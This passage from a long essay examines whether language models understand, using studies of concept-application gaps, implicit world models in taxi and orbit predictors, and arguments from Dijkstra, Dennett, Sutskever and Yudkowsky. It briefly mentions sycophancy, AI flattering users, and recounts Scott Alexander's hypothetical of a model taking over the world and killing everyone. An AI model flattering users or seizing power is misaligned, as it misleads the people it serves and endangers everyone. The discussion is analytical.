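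The models failed 40% of the time at producing examples and 40% of the time at editing them. When judging examples, they answered about 28% of the questions wrongly. The paper reports this as a failure rate of 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate so that 1 stands for guessing, which would get half of these questions right.

The researchers also had models produce an example (or a deliberate non-example) of a concept and then judge, in a separate conversation, whether it fit. GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time, which suggests it had no settled idea of the concept, right or wrong. Models that reason before answering contradicted themselves much less, but they weren't always better at using the concepts. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, failed at 52% of the editing tasks, while DeepSeek-V3, a related model that doesn't reason first, failed at 36%.

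The weak point of the paper by Mancoridis and colleagues is its assumption that no human would combine a correct definition with such failures. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. The student who recited Euclid's proof and then called 30,031 a prime did something very similar. The researchers anticipated part of this objection. When they counted a concept as understood only if the model had also judged several examples correctly, its later answers improved only a little. They also give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. But they didn't give people the same tasks, so the human rate of such failures is unknown. The post's author guesses that it would be below the 20–30% he calculates for the models, but he gets that range by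 halving all three rates, when only the one for judging examples had been doubled.

That guess is plausible for rhyme schemes, since a person who can explain ABAB can nearly always hear whether four lines fit it, but it is less obvious for game theory. The experiment shows that, for these seven models, a correct definition was weak evidence that the model could use the concept, but not that this gap between defining and using is unique to machines.

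All seven models are now old, and their rates may not hold for current ones. Newer studies have found related gaps by other methods. *KLEAR* (2026) gave eight models questions in Korean that required the same knowledge but increasing skill in applying it. When the researchers included the knowledge in the question, accuracy at the most demanding level ranged from 62.7% to 94.3%. Adding statements about how to apply it raised every model's score by 2.9 to 15.3 points. So the models still made some errors when they were given the facts, though the best model made few.

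*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that models noticed when somebody used a term in the wrong context but couldn't reliably tell a correct definition from a subtly false one. They sometimes rejected correct definitions because of connections they had made up. The models would have looked competent if they had only been asked to use the terms in conversation.

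### Good predictions without a coherent map

A program can make nearly perfect predictions without knowing anything about the situation. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which the players keep going until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a column is hardly ever full.

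They propose comparing sequences to solve this. Two routes through a city that end at the same corner allow all the same onward journeys, while two that end at different corners differ in at least one. A model with a coherent map should treat the first pair alike and the second pair differently, and researchers can check this from its outputs without examining the network's internals.

They trained models on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, such as "north, east, east". The training data gave either the shortest route for each journey, a shortest route under varying traffic, or a random route. In the table, "same corner" measures whether the model allowed the same onward directions after two routes to the same place, and "different corners" measures the share of true differences between two places that it detected. A perfect map would score 1 on every measure.

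| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds location | Same corner | Different corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, varying traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random wander | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new journeys. Yet it usually failed to recognise that two routes had led to the same place. A probe could find the taxi's location in more than 90% of cases, but the model didn't use that location consistently.

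When the researchers drew the street map implied by the routes from the model trained on random wandering, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To check whether a few slips could explain this, they took routes from the real map and added errors at the same rate. The resulting map looked much more like Manhattan. The faulty maps also led to failures when the researchers forced detours on the models. The two trained on shortest routes soon stopped finding valid ways to the destination, while the one trained on random wandering did much better.

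The taxi models aren't language models, but the researchers also tried a small version of the test on language models. In the test, Ana, Ben and Cal sit in three seats. "Ana is in seat 1 and Ben is in seat 2" describes the same arrangement as "Ana is in seat 1 and Cal is in seat 3", so any statement consistent with one description is consistent with the other. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that fully specified the seating, but scored only 0.21 on treating equivalent descriptions alike. The best of the eight models scored 0.53 on that measure.

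These scores depend on a threshold because a language model gives some probability to almost every continuation, so the researchers have to decide how probable a continuation must be to count as allowed. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a test for world models that avoids such sensitive thresholds. But the detours support the same conclusion without any threshold.

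A later experiment used planets. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted orbits in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. If it had learned Newton's mechanics, this should have been easy, because the force follows directly from the masses and the distance:

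F = G m₁m₂ / r²

The network's predictions were poor. The researchers searched for a formula that fitted those predictions and got a different, meaningless one for each of five samples of solar systems. When they applied the same search to a simple predictor that had the true masses, positions and velocities, they found Newton's law every time.

This is good evidence that the network lacked Newton's understanding of orbits, but not that it fell below human level. Kepler predicted orbits very well, and he died before Newton discovered the law of gravitation. Most people who can catch a ball would also fail a test on forces. The taxi experiment is a fairer comparison with people, because a driver who knows Manhattan can find a way round a closed street.

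The 2025 experiments also help explain why researchers disagree about Othello-GPT. When Vafa and colleagues trained an Othello model to output the whole board, it often produced a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. It had kept as much of the board as it needed for the next move. A model can therefore use a real internal representation of the game, as the earlier experiments on flipping discs suggest, without having a complete one that it can use for other tasks.

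General-purpose models did little better on a small test of forces. The researchers gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's position at 450 points in time, along with the size of the force at 10 of them, and asked for the rest. Most of the predictions were poor, although Newton's law surely appears many times in the models' training data. But the researchers didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, used only five solar systems, and didn't give the test to physicists.

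Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that some newer models can build a more coherent picture when they write it down. While playing, Astra kept notes in its own shorthand on where objects were and which actions changed them. In another set-up, where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened next. This is close to what the taxi models lacked, but it doesn't replicate the taxi and orbit experiments. Those tested what a network had absorbed from training, while Astra built its model of each game explicitly.

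### Whether the kind of error matters

In 2020, Gary Marcus, one of the three critics who later replied to the *Nature* comment, published a list of mistakes by GPT-2, an early language model. When he described six frogs on a log, with two leaving and three joining, GPT-2 put the total at seventeen. When he asked where someone's clothes were after they had been left at the dry cleaner's, it put them at the person's mother's house. Marcus took such answers as evidence that predicting words doesn't produce an understanding of the situations the words describe.

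Two years later, the blogger Scott Alexander replied that GPT-3, a larger model of the same kind, answered many of these questions correctly, and predicted that still larger models would make fewer such mistakes. He was clearly right about questions like the one about frogs. Within a few years of 2020, systems of this kind could keep track of the frogs, so their earlier mistakes had not shown that they never could.

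But the exchange is limited evidence for either side. A published list of questions can end up in the next model's training data, and a larger model may answer those questions correctly without fixing whatever caused the earlier errors. The taxi-route experiments are harder to dismiss in this way, because they measure consistency over thousands of randomly drawn cases. Their results are about particular models, though, and newer models could overturn them too.

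People who think models understand often respond to lists of model errors by pointing out that humans make mistakes too. They are right that mistakes alone don't show a lack of understanding. An unusual mistake doesn't prove much by itself either, since an alien could understand a subject well and still make mistakes on things we find easy.

However, some errors involve the very thing the system is supposed to understand. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a test in which GPT-4 had to decode messages in a simple code. It succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. The decoding steps are the same in both cases, so someone who understood them should do about equally well. People also rely on what they expect to read, but a gap this large suggests that GPT-4 was often guessing a probable sentence instead of applying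 the code. Reasoning models do much better, though the probability of the answer still affects their accuracy.

The same book describes models that could name a celebrity's parent but couldn't name the celebrity when given the parent. People have some similar trouble, such as when they try to say the alphabet backwards. But if you have just been told that Ivan's godmother is Olga, you can say whose godmother Olga is. If a model can't work this out from what it learned in training, it has stored the sentence but not the relation the sentence describes, or at least not in a form it can use.

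So it matters which ability an error reflects. Astra did worse because it couldn't keep its earlier reasoning, so its errors were evidence about its memory. But if a model defines the ABAB rhyme scheme and then writes four lines that don't rhyme, the failure counts directly against its understanding of ABAB, however good the definition was.

The kind of error a model makes also matters to people who rely on it, even if they have no view about whether it understands. We trust one another partly by extrapolating from a few good answers, and we are used to the ways people fail. If a friend had explained to Marta why people tell white lies, she could trust him not to ask her in front of Ivan what colour was replacing the green. She would have less reason to trust a model that gave the same explanation. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) found gaps of 21 to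 72 percentage points, on one test, between answering direct questions about what people know and applying the answers. Before relying on a model's tact, she would do better to test it on a few awkward situations.

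## Why some say the practical question matters more

Marta could run that test without any opinion about whether the model understands tact. If it kept her secret in ten awkward situations out of ten, she might reasonably stop asking. Many people take this attitude to AI in general, but they often run together three different claims:

- The question of whether a machine really understands is meaningless.
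- The question has a meaning, but nobody can settle it.
- Somebody could settle it, but few decisions depend on the answer.

Nobody can consistently hold all three, since a meaningless question has no answer for anyone to find. They also need different arguments.

### Whether submarines can swim

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra is often quoted in support of the practical view. In his 1984 conference talk *The threats to computing science*, he complained that the founders of computing had left people confused about what the subject was. He said John von Neumann had drawn wild analogies between computers and brains, and Turing had looked for ways to settle whether machines can think, a question Dijkstra called "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". This is a little unfair to Turing, who had set that question aside for a more testable one.

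He gave no argument, but one is easy to supply. Everyone agrees that a submarine moves under water, has a propeller to drive it and has no limbs. Whether this counts as swimming is a question about an English word, and a sailor who learned the answer would know nothing new about how deep the submarine could dive. Similarly, once we know everything a program can do and how it does it, the only remaining question may be how far to stretch the word "understand". Dijkstra makes a related point in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, where he says that people plan for the future in "yesterday's vocabulary", although the old words don't quite fit.

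The comparison works because everyone agrees on how submarines move. The dispute between Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode may be similar, since they agree on every fact about their two programs. But most disputes about language models are partly about facts that choosing a definition can't settle, such as whether a model has a coherent picture of a situation or only a collection of shortcuts.

Dijkstra also said "relevant", not "meaningful", so his remark fits the claim that little depends on the answer at least as well as the claim that the question is meaningless. He later wrote an essay whose title van Tuyl (2012) translated as *How unimportant it is whether submarines can swim*. In *Can Submarines Swim?*, Poundstone (2015) also reads the remark this way and complains that people keep asking how closely machines can duplicate human intelligence, "as if that is the real point". Dijkstra wasn't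 praising the machines, however. In *A somewhat open letter to Nils J. Nilsson*, he called automatic theorem proving a respectable branch of AI and said that was about the best he could say of the field.

Another argument for calling the question meaningless is that nobody can define understanding precisely enough to cover every case. John McCarthy objected to demands for such precision in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), his notes on a paper by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He thought that belief and similar concepts have meaning only within approximate theories, and that insisting on a test for every conceivable situation needlessly destroys them. For example, Leeds is north of London even though nothing is north of the North Pole.

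### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use what it is made of and the laws of nature, as a cook does when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its designer intended. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The intentional stance has four steps:

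1. Treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want.
4. Predict that it will act to get what it wants, in the light of what it believes.

People ordinarily predict one another by considering what the other person knows and wants, and this also works on a chess computer. You can expect the computer not to take your knight because it "knows" that it would then lose a rook, even if you have never seen its code.

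Dennett claims that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer in the fullest sense. He contrasts this with two familiar views. One is that having a belief is like having a virus, an inner fact that observers can only guess at from outside. The other is that it is like having style, which depends on who is judging. Dennett thinks belief is an objective matter, but that only someone who uses the strategy can detect it, and only the strategy's success can confirm it.

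If Dennett is right, it makes no sense to ask whether a system we can predict this well *really* has beliefs. His argument is the most carefully worked-out support for the first claim, but it supports only part of it. Dennett thinks questions about belief are meaningful and that we answer them by making predictions.

One objection is that Dennett's standard is too broad. He says the strategy works on thermostats, and even on lightning, which "wants" to find the best way to the ground. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, proposes a stricter condition. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers just those cases, but saying that the animal wants food unifies them. A thermostat doesn't meet this condition, because one simple mechanism explains everything it does.

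Another objection is that beliefs might exist only for observers with limited powers. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone and so didn't need to attribute beliefs to them. In *The intentional stance*, he replies that the Martians would miss patterns that are really there. They could calculate every movement of Marta's hand as she phoned the decorator. But unless they saw her as wanting white walls, they wouldn't notice that an email or a visit would have served the same purpose.

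By Dennett's standard, the evidence about language models is mixed. Chen and colleagues describe "sycophancy", the tendency of AI systems to flatter users or agree with them even when the users are wrong. Someone who treats a model as wanting to please will predict this correctly, but treating GPT-4 as knowing how to decode a cipher won't help them predict how much worse it does when the hidden message is an unlikely sentence. The design stance works better for the cipher, because someone who knows that the model learned to produce probable text would expect the difference. So although Dennett's view makes belief a practical question, fluent conversation isn't enough to answer it.

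### Whether anyone could settle it

Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) give the best defence of the claim that nobody can settle the question, in *Large Language Models*. They complain that critics who deny that language models have "real" understanding seldom say what real understanding is. Many of these critics rely on Searle's Chinese room, so van Dijk and colleagues imagine the room with someone inside who does know Chinese, and who has beliefs and something to communicate. The people outside can't tell the difference, because they get the same replies. Van Dijk and colleagues conclude from this that we have no access to the mental states of other people or machines.

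They think we attribute such states anyway because it is useful. If we see someone running towards a bus stop and suppose he wants to catch the bus, we can predict that he may wave to the driver without knowing anything about his nerves. The same approach often works with a language model. A user who thinks the model has confused two people called Ivan knows what to clear up in her next message. The approach works less well for landing a rover on Mars, which requires physics.

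Van Dijk and colleagues say they are explaining a practice, not recommending it. They also accept that scientists may have reasons to avoid it. A scientific description should fit with other accepted theories and cover a wide range of cases, whereas an everyday description only has to be convenient.

This is a good account of why people talk to language models as they do, but it doesn't show that the question of understanding can't be settled. Geologists know that part of the Earth's core is liquid from the way earthquake waves travel, though nobody has seen it. Researchers can study a language model more directly, by changing what it represents and checking whether its answers change too, as they did with the spider and the ant. Van Dijk and colleagues don't object to this kind of research. It may be impossible to find out whether a machine has subjective experience, so if understanding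 requires experience, they may be right that nobody can settle the question. But someone who thinks understanding consists in grasping how things relate to each other has no reason to give up.

They also use "useful" too broadly. They count both better predictions and the consolation someone might get from a virtual friend as benefits of attributing mental states. These benefits can conflict. A man who believes that his companion program cares about him may sleep better, but he may also expect it to notice when he is in danger, which puts him at risk if it doesn't. A comforting belief can be worth having and still be false, so the comfort is no reason to think that the program cares.

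### Alexander's archaeologists

Scott Alexander, the blogger who debated GPT-2's mistakes with Marcus, argued that the answer wouldn't matter. He imagined a future language model that takes over the world and kills everyone. Thousands of years later, alien archaeologists find that its training data included Alexander the Great and Caesar, and conclude that it was only matching the pattern of what the two men did, adjusted for modern times. Scott Alexander responded "So . . . what?" to the aliens' opinion that the model never showed any true intelligence.

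At the time, he was close to undecided about whether larger networks would come to model the world as people do, so he wasn't conceding that language models lack understanding. He argued that a system could be just as powerful and dangerous even if they didn't. He also recalled Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 prediction that a program able to beat chess grandmasters would also be able to decide that chess was boring and that it preferred writing poetry. Deep Blue later beat grandmasters but couldn't even play draughts. People have often been wrong about which abilities require a mind, so "it has no mind" is a poor reason to think that a system can't do something.

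The story is convincing partly because we know how it ends. Before the takeover, anyone who said that the system was only matching patterns was probably predicting that it would fail in situations unlike those in its training data. The people deciding whether to switch it on would have needed to know whether that was true. By the time the archaeologists arrive, that prediction has proved wrong, and "only matching patterns" merely describes how the system works. Alexander's story shows that this description is no comfort once a system has succeeded, but it doesn't show that understanding is irrelevant to whether a system will succeed.

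### Equal scores under old conditions

People usually have to decide before they know how things will turn out. Bieger and Thórisson (2017), in *Evaluating Understanding*, argue that this makes understanding a practical matter. They take it to consist in building and using a model of what causes what in the thing understood. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can test a system in every situation it might meet, especially situations that nobody has foreseen.
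2. A system that has memorised answers, or learned which things tend to go together, can do well as long as conditions stay the same.
3. When conditions change, it has no systematic way to adapt what it knows, because it doesn't grasp what made that knowledge true.
4. So anyone who will rely on a system under new conditions has a reason to find out whether it understands.

They accept that some tasks don't require understanding. Memorisation can work well for a task that never changes, and correlations are often enough for prediction.

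One of their examples is an electronic circuit that adds three binary digits, A, B and C, each 0 or 1, to give a total between 0 and 3. Suppose two programs predict the circuit's output. The first stores the correct total for each of the eight possible inputs. The second represents the circuit as three wires leading to something that adds up whatever arrives. Both predict all eight totals correctly, and the first program's table, unlike LOOK-UP's, has no gaps that a new question could expose. No further test of the working circuit's totals could therefore tell the programs apart.

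Then the wire carrying C comes loose, so the circuit receives a 0 there whatever C is, and the correct total becomes A + B. Someone reports the fault to both programs. The total stays the same for the four inputs in which C is 0 and is one lower for the other four. For example, 1, 1 and 1 now give 2. The first program has nothing in it that corresponds to a wire, so it still answers 3, and its score falls to 4 out of 8. The second stops counting C and still scores 8.

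The original scores would have given an engineer no reason to prefer either program. If she had known how they worked, she would have known which one to use in a building with old wiring.

A defender of the practical view could reply that she should have tested the programs with a loose wire. That test would have covered this fault, but wires can also touch, components can fail, signals can arrive late, and these faults can occur together. At some point she has to judge how a program will behave in cases she hasn't tried, and for that she needs some idea of whether it has grasped how the circuit works, even if she never uses the word "understanding".

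The taxi-route models are a real example of this. Their scores on legal turns were nearly perfect, but forced detours revealed differences that those scores had not shown.

Bieger and Thórisson propose four kinds of test, which they illustrate with the parts of such circuits:

- **Prediction**, including reasoning backwards. An AND gate gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 1 reveals the inputs.
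- **Achieving goals**, such as getting a particular output at a particular time when the system controls only some of the inputs.
- **Explanation.** If input A has been on all along and the gate's output came on only when B did, a good explanation of the change mentions B.
- **Re-creation**, such as building an OR gate, which gives 1 if either input is 1, from an AND gate and three NOT gates, which turn 1 into 0 and 0 into 1.

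They think a system without understanding might pass some of these tests but is unlikely to pass them all. They also suggest changing the conditions, for instance by asking someone who knows tennis how to play it in near-weightlessness. When they wrote this, hardly any AI system could explain itself. Language models now explain things fluently, but some have defined concepts correctly and then failed to apply them, so a good explanation alone is weaker evidence of understanding than it was.

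Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4 could score in the top 10% on the bar exam, which American law graduates take to qualify as lawyers. But such a score may be weaker evidence of how well a model would handle new cases than of how well a graduate would.

On this argument, people want reliable behaviour from a system, but they can't always judge reliability without asking about understanding. This gives them a reason to ask only some questions about understanding. Searle would say that neither of the two circuit programs understands anything, and the engineer could agree with him and still choose the second. She cares whether a program has the right structure inside it and uses it, not whether its symbols mean anything to the program.

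### When inner facts matter for their own sake

Some things people care about don't depend on predictions. Suppose Marta writes to a friend about her father's death and gets a kind, perceptive reply. A week later, she finds out that a program wrote it. The reply did comfort her, but she may now feel she has lost something. Chen and colleagues cite research on the "artificial empathy paradox", in which empathy from an AI system loses its perceived value once people realise it is artificial.

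If the value depended only on what Marta believes, it would be better not to tell her. Many people would reject that advice, which suggests that they want to be understood, not just to feel understood. Marta may be wrong to assume that the program understood nothing. If it did understand her, that would matter to her, even if it didn't affect any future reply.

Blame also depends partly on a person's state of mind. Dennett remarks that "I didn't know the gun was loaded" is hard to believe from someone who watched somebody load it. We infer what people know from what they have seen, and blame them accordingly. This inference is less safe for a language model, which may be unable to use a fact that was in its training data. When a model gives harmful advice, however, we can often hold the developer, the company that deployed it or the user responsible for what they could have foreseen, without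 taking a view about the model's mind. To blame the model itself, we would need to know whether it understood what it was doing.

Whether we owe a system moral consideration probably depends more on whether it can have experiences than on how much it understands. A mouse can suffer even though it understands very little, while a program might understand circuits perfectly without feeling anything. We may never be able to find out whether a machine has experiences, but the question would still matter. An anaesthetist who can't be sure that a patient would feel an operation still gives the anaesthetic.

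### Which decisions depend on understanding

Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists who disagree about whether an AI system understands anxiety. One has evidence about its internal representations, another about its performance, a third about its history and a fourth about whether it experiences anxiety. For deciding whether to let the system prescribe medication, evidence about its performance and internal representations seems the most useful, because it helps predict what the system would do with an unusual patient. A patient who wants to talk to someone who knows what anxiety is like may care more about whether the system experiences it. Other decisions also differ in how much understanding matters and in which sense.

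| Decision | Main question | How understanding matters |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying a system | How well will it do the job, including when conditions change? | It helps to predict behaviour in untested cases |
| Relying on its advice | Is it likely to be right about this case? | It matters more for unusual cases |
| Estimating its dangers | What could it do, and what is it likely to do? | It matters if it affects what the system can do in new situations |
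| Assigning blame | Who could have foreseen and prevented the harm? | It matters if we want to blame the system itself |
| Owing it consideration | Can it have experiences, such as suffering? | It may not matter at all |

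## Predicting human motives as a test of generality

People deciding whether to deploy an AI system, or whether to take its advice about an unusual case, want to know how it will perform in untested situations. It would help to find an ability so dependent on other abilities that a system could hardly have it without them. Hofstadter once expected chess to be such an ability, but he was wrong. Modelling human motives looks like a better candidate. Working out why someone booked a decorator for a Thursday, for example, could require knowledge of paint, working hours, family relationships and lying.

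### Motives, beliefs, intentions and emotions

A motive is what moves a person to act, such as a desire, an aim, a fear or a value. Marta's wish not to hurt Ivan is a motive. She also believes that he works on Thursdays, but she only uses that belief to work out how to get what she wants. If she didn't mind him finding the decorator there, the belief wouldn't affect what she did. She intends to have the kitchen painted white on Thursday, but somebody else could have the same intention with a different motive, such as saving money because decorators charge less midweek. Her dismay when she first saw the green was an emotion. Emotions often lead to motives, but she could have felt the dismay and left the kitchen as it was.

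Theory of mind covers all of these, but a test of one may not test the others. In a typical false-belief test, a child hears that a girl put her marble in a basket and went out, and that someone then moved it to a box. The child is then asked where the girl will look for it. To answer, the child has to work out what the girl believes, but not her motive, since she obviously wants her marble.

One motive can also explain another. Marta chose Thursday to avoid Ivan, she wanted to avoid him so that they wouldn't discuss the paint, and she didn't want to discuss it because that would hurt him. All three are correct answers to "Why Thursday?", so an examiner has to decide how far back an answer should go.

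### Reasoning backwards from an action

Since nobody can see a motive, an observer has to work back to it from what the person does. Bayes' rule gives the form of the reasoning:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To score each possible goal, the formula multiplies how likely the goal was beforehand by how likely the action would be if the person had that goal. Dividing each score by the total turns the scores into probabilities.

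Suppose a woman walks past a café near her office and goes into one much further away. Before she set out, an observer gave a probability of 0.7 to her only wanting coffee and 0.3 to her meeting a friend at the far café. Someone who only wanted coffee would walk past the near café 10% of the time, and someone meeting a friend at the far one would do so 90% of the time.

| Goal | Before | Probability of the walk | Score | After |
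|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants coffee | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Is meeting a friend | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.79 |

The walk has made the less likely goal the more likely one. Cognitive scientists call this kind of reasoning inverse planning. It reverses Dennett's intentional stance by reasoning from the action to the motive. It shares his assumption that people act sensibly given their beliefs, so an observer who is wrong about her beliefs can also be wrong about her motive. If she thought the near café was closed, she would have walked past it 90% of the time whichever goal she had. The scores would then be 0.63 and 0.27, which puts the probabilities back at 0.7 and 0.3, so the observer would have learned nothing from the walk.

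The formula doesn't supply the list of goals. Suppose the woman comes out alone a minute later, carrying a paper cup, and that this would happen half the time if she wanted coffee and 2% of the time if she was meeting a friend. The scores become 0.035 and 0.0054, so coffee is now the more likely goal, with a probability of 0.87. But coffee still doesn't explain why she walked so far for it. Perhaps her former husband works at the near café. An observer who never thought of this has in effect given it a probability of zero, and no later evidence can raise that probability, because zero times anything is zero. The low scores suggest that an explanation may be missing, but they can't be used to identify it.

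She may want both to get coffee and to avoid her former husband, but the calculation treats these goals as exclusive. To allow for both, it would need a separate entry for each combination of goals, and ten goals that can each be present or absent make 1,024 combinations. People somehow think of the two or three worth considering. To do that, they need to know about divorce and cafés and sense which parts of that knowledge are relevant, all before the calculation can start.

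### The case for the test

In premises, the argument that motives are a telling test runs:

1. People's motives are hidden, and what people say about them is often incomplete or false.
2. Very different motives, or several at once, can lie behind the same action.
3. Working out which motives are even possible takes wide knowledge of such things as money, law, illness and family life.
4. New situations combine these in ways that no stock of examples covers.
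5. So a system that reliably predicts motives in new situations must have wide knowledge and apply it flexibly.
6. Having wide knowledge and applying it flexibly is most of what generality is, so reliable success would be strong evidence of generality.

A farmer sells a field to his nephew for a tenth of what it is worth. He may want to keep it out of a divorce settlement or away from his creditors, or he may be repaying the nephew for six years of unpaid work. A lawyer would probably think of the divorce first, and a neighbour would think of the nephew's work. Someone who knew nothing about divorce settlements or the nephew's work couldn't begin to guess. If we then learn that the farmer has three months to live, we have to reconsider all the guesses.

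Examples like this make the first three premises hard to dispute. The word "reliably" in premise 5 is more of a problem, because most of what people do is easy to explain. A man running towards a bus stop wants to catch the bus. A system that knew only commonplace explanations could get a high average on a test full of such cases. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on what ever larger networks might learn, Gwern Branwen (2020) makes the related point that people all manage everyday actions about equally well and differ mainly in the rare choices. A test of motives would need to score the rare cases separately.

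Premise 1 also makes the test hard to mark, because a motive hidden from the system is usually hidden from the examiner too. With a story, the examiner can appeal to the author or to what most readers think. With a real person, she normally has to check a prediction about what the person will do, and a system can get this right for the wrong reason. For example, one observer may think the farmer is cheating his wife and another that he is rewarding his nephew, but both expect him to sign the contract. To find out which observer is right, the examiner needs a case in which the two motives lead to different actions. If the couple called off the divorce, the farmer would probably cancel the sale if he had been hiding the field from his wife, but would go ahead if he had been rewarding his nephew.

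A good test therefore has to ask what people would do if things had been different, which is also Woodward's standard for understanding.

### What predicting text would require

No developer could write out everything a system must know to infer people's motives, but Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, has argued that a network could learn it from text. In Clearer Thinking's *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022), a podcast interview, he imagined a system that has read a mystery novel up to the point where the detective is about to name the criminal. If the system can guess the next word, the criminal's name, or at least narrow it down to two or three people, Sutskever thinks it must have gone deep into the meaning of the novel. He called this an intuitive argument. He also called understanding a "nebulous concept" and said that how well a network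 guesses the next word is very easy to measure.

The measure is the penalty of −log P that training tries to reduce, which is in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. If the network gives eight suspects equal probability, the penalty for the murderer's name is 3 bits. If it has narrowed them down to two equally likely suspects, the penalty is 1 bit. Whatever it inferred about the crime has therefore reduced the penalty by 2 bits, once, in a book of perhaps 500,000 characters, or by 0.000004 bits per character. Training rewards the network for solving the murder, but much less than for learning to spell.

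Branwen thinks a network needs understanding to make such tiny reductions in prediction error. He describes training as a series of increasingly hard lessons. A network that guesses blindly has an error of 8 bits per character. Learning which letters are common reduces this to about 5, and by about 2 its sentences have started to make sense. He estimates that people reach about 0.7. Once the network has learned everything easy, its remaining errors are ones like forgetting which characters in a story are dead, or losing track of a dozen people at dinner who are all scheming for power. He argues that the network would need a theory of mind to remove those errors, and that ideal prediction would require "nothing less than true understanding".

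Branwen also gives reasons for doubt. Learning the lessons might take more text than exists, or the network might keep absorbing facts and never reach the harder lessons. He says he had always found the argument logically impeccable but unconvincing, and that GPT-3's results changed his mind about what training larger networks could do.

In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever applied the argument to people. He said that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. In his view, people's behaviour comes from their thoughts, feelings and ideas, so a good enough predictor could deduce these from text. It could then work out what a person wiser than anyone alive would do.

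Sutskever's argument depends on a model predicting "well enough", but it is unclear how well that is. The taxi-route and planet networks predicted almost perfectly, yet researchers found no coherent map in the first and no Newtonian mechanics in the second. Sutskever could reply that their predictions weren't good enough, since the first failed on detours and the second on questions about forces. But "well enough" could then end up meaning "as well as something that understands", and we could no longer use the argument to learn anything about a particular model.

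A reader can also name the culprit in a detective novel without understanding the motive. They may notice that only the doctor could have caught the 4.15 train, or they may have read forty such novels and suspect whoever seems least likely. If the network trained on reviews that gave away the ending, it could name the culprit without understanding the story.

Sutskever has become more cautious about what the networks learn. In a second interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he said that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". This doesn't contradict his earlier argument, which was about what very good prediction would require, but it suggests that the models did not yet predict that well.

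### Predicting a speaker and being one

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argues that a network trained on human writing could learn to do more than the writers did, because predicting what a person writes can be much harder than writing it. For example, a web page might list products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever wrote "30,031, 59, 509" could start with the two primes and multiply them. A network that reads from left to right sees 30,031 first, and has to factor it to predict what comes next.

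Predicting what people do can also be harder than doing it. Someone making up a string of nonsense words can produce the next one without effort, but a mind that could give that word a 20% chance in advance, perhaps after reading everything he had ever posted online, would have to know him extraordinarily well. Similarly, a person can make a mistake without any theory of why, but predicting which mistake he will make requires some grasp of how he thinks. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who can play a muddled man perfectly without being muddled herself.

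If he is right, a model could predict Marta's motives without sharing them or working internally as she does. That makes it harder to infer from its predictions that it understands people in the way humans do. Predicting motives can still test generality, because the test doesn't require the system to have those motives itself.

Yudkowsky also wrote that the networks' training task is "harder than being an actual human". One reader objected that being human has no fixed level of difficulty either, since cleverer people do better at it. Another objected that a task has a difficulty only once you say how well it must be done, and that predicting text fairly well is easier than predicting it almost perfectly. A third defended a weaker reading, that training keeps rewarding improvement after a network reaches human ability. Yudkowsky said he had intended this weaker reading. The third reader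 also noted that it is true of practically any task, including chess.

The weaker claim seems right, and it refutes the idea that text written by people must limit a network to what people can do. But the comparison with chess also shows that the claim is little evidence of generality, since chess programs kept improving long after they had passed the best people and still couldn't do anything else. Text differs from chess because it covers every subject, and the argument for generality depends on this breadth. Motives are only part of it. Yudkowsky's examples include the results sections of scientific papers, which a predictor could get right only by knowing how the experiments would come out.

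He was also writing only about prediction. One of his readers pointed out that developers now add so much other training that the limits of pure text prediction have little practical importance.

### The Marcus and Brundage bet

Two people who disagree about AI have managed to agree on a test that includes motives. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published the terms of a bet. Gary Marcus is the critic who collected GPT-2's mistakes. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, had left OpenAI two months earlier and expected rapid progress. They chose ten tasks:

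1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow the twists, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters' conflicts and motivations and how these changed.
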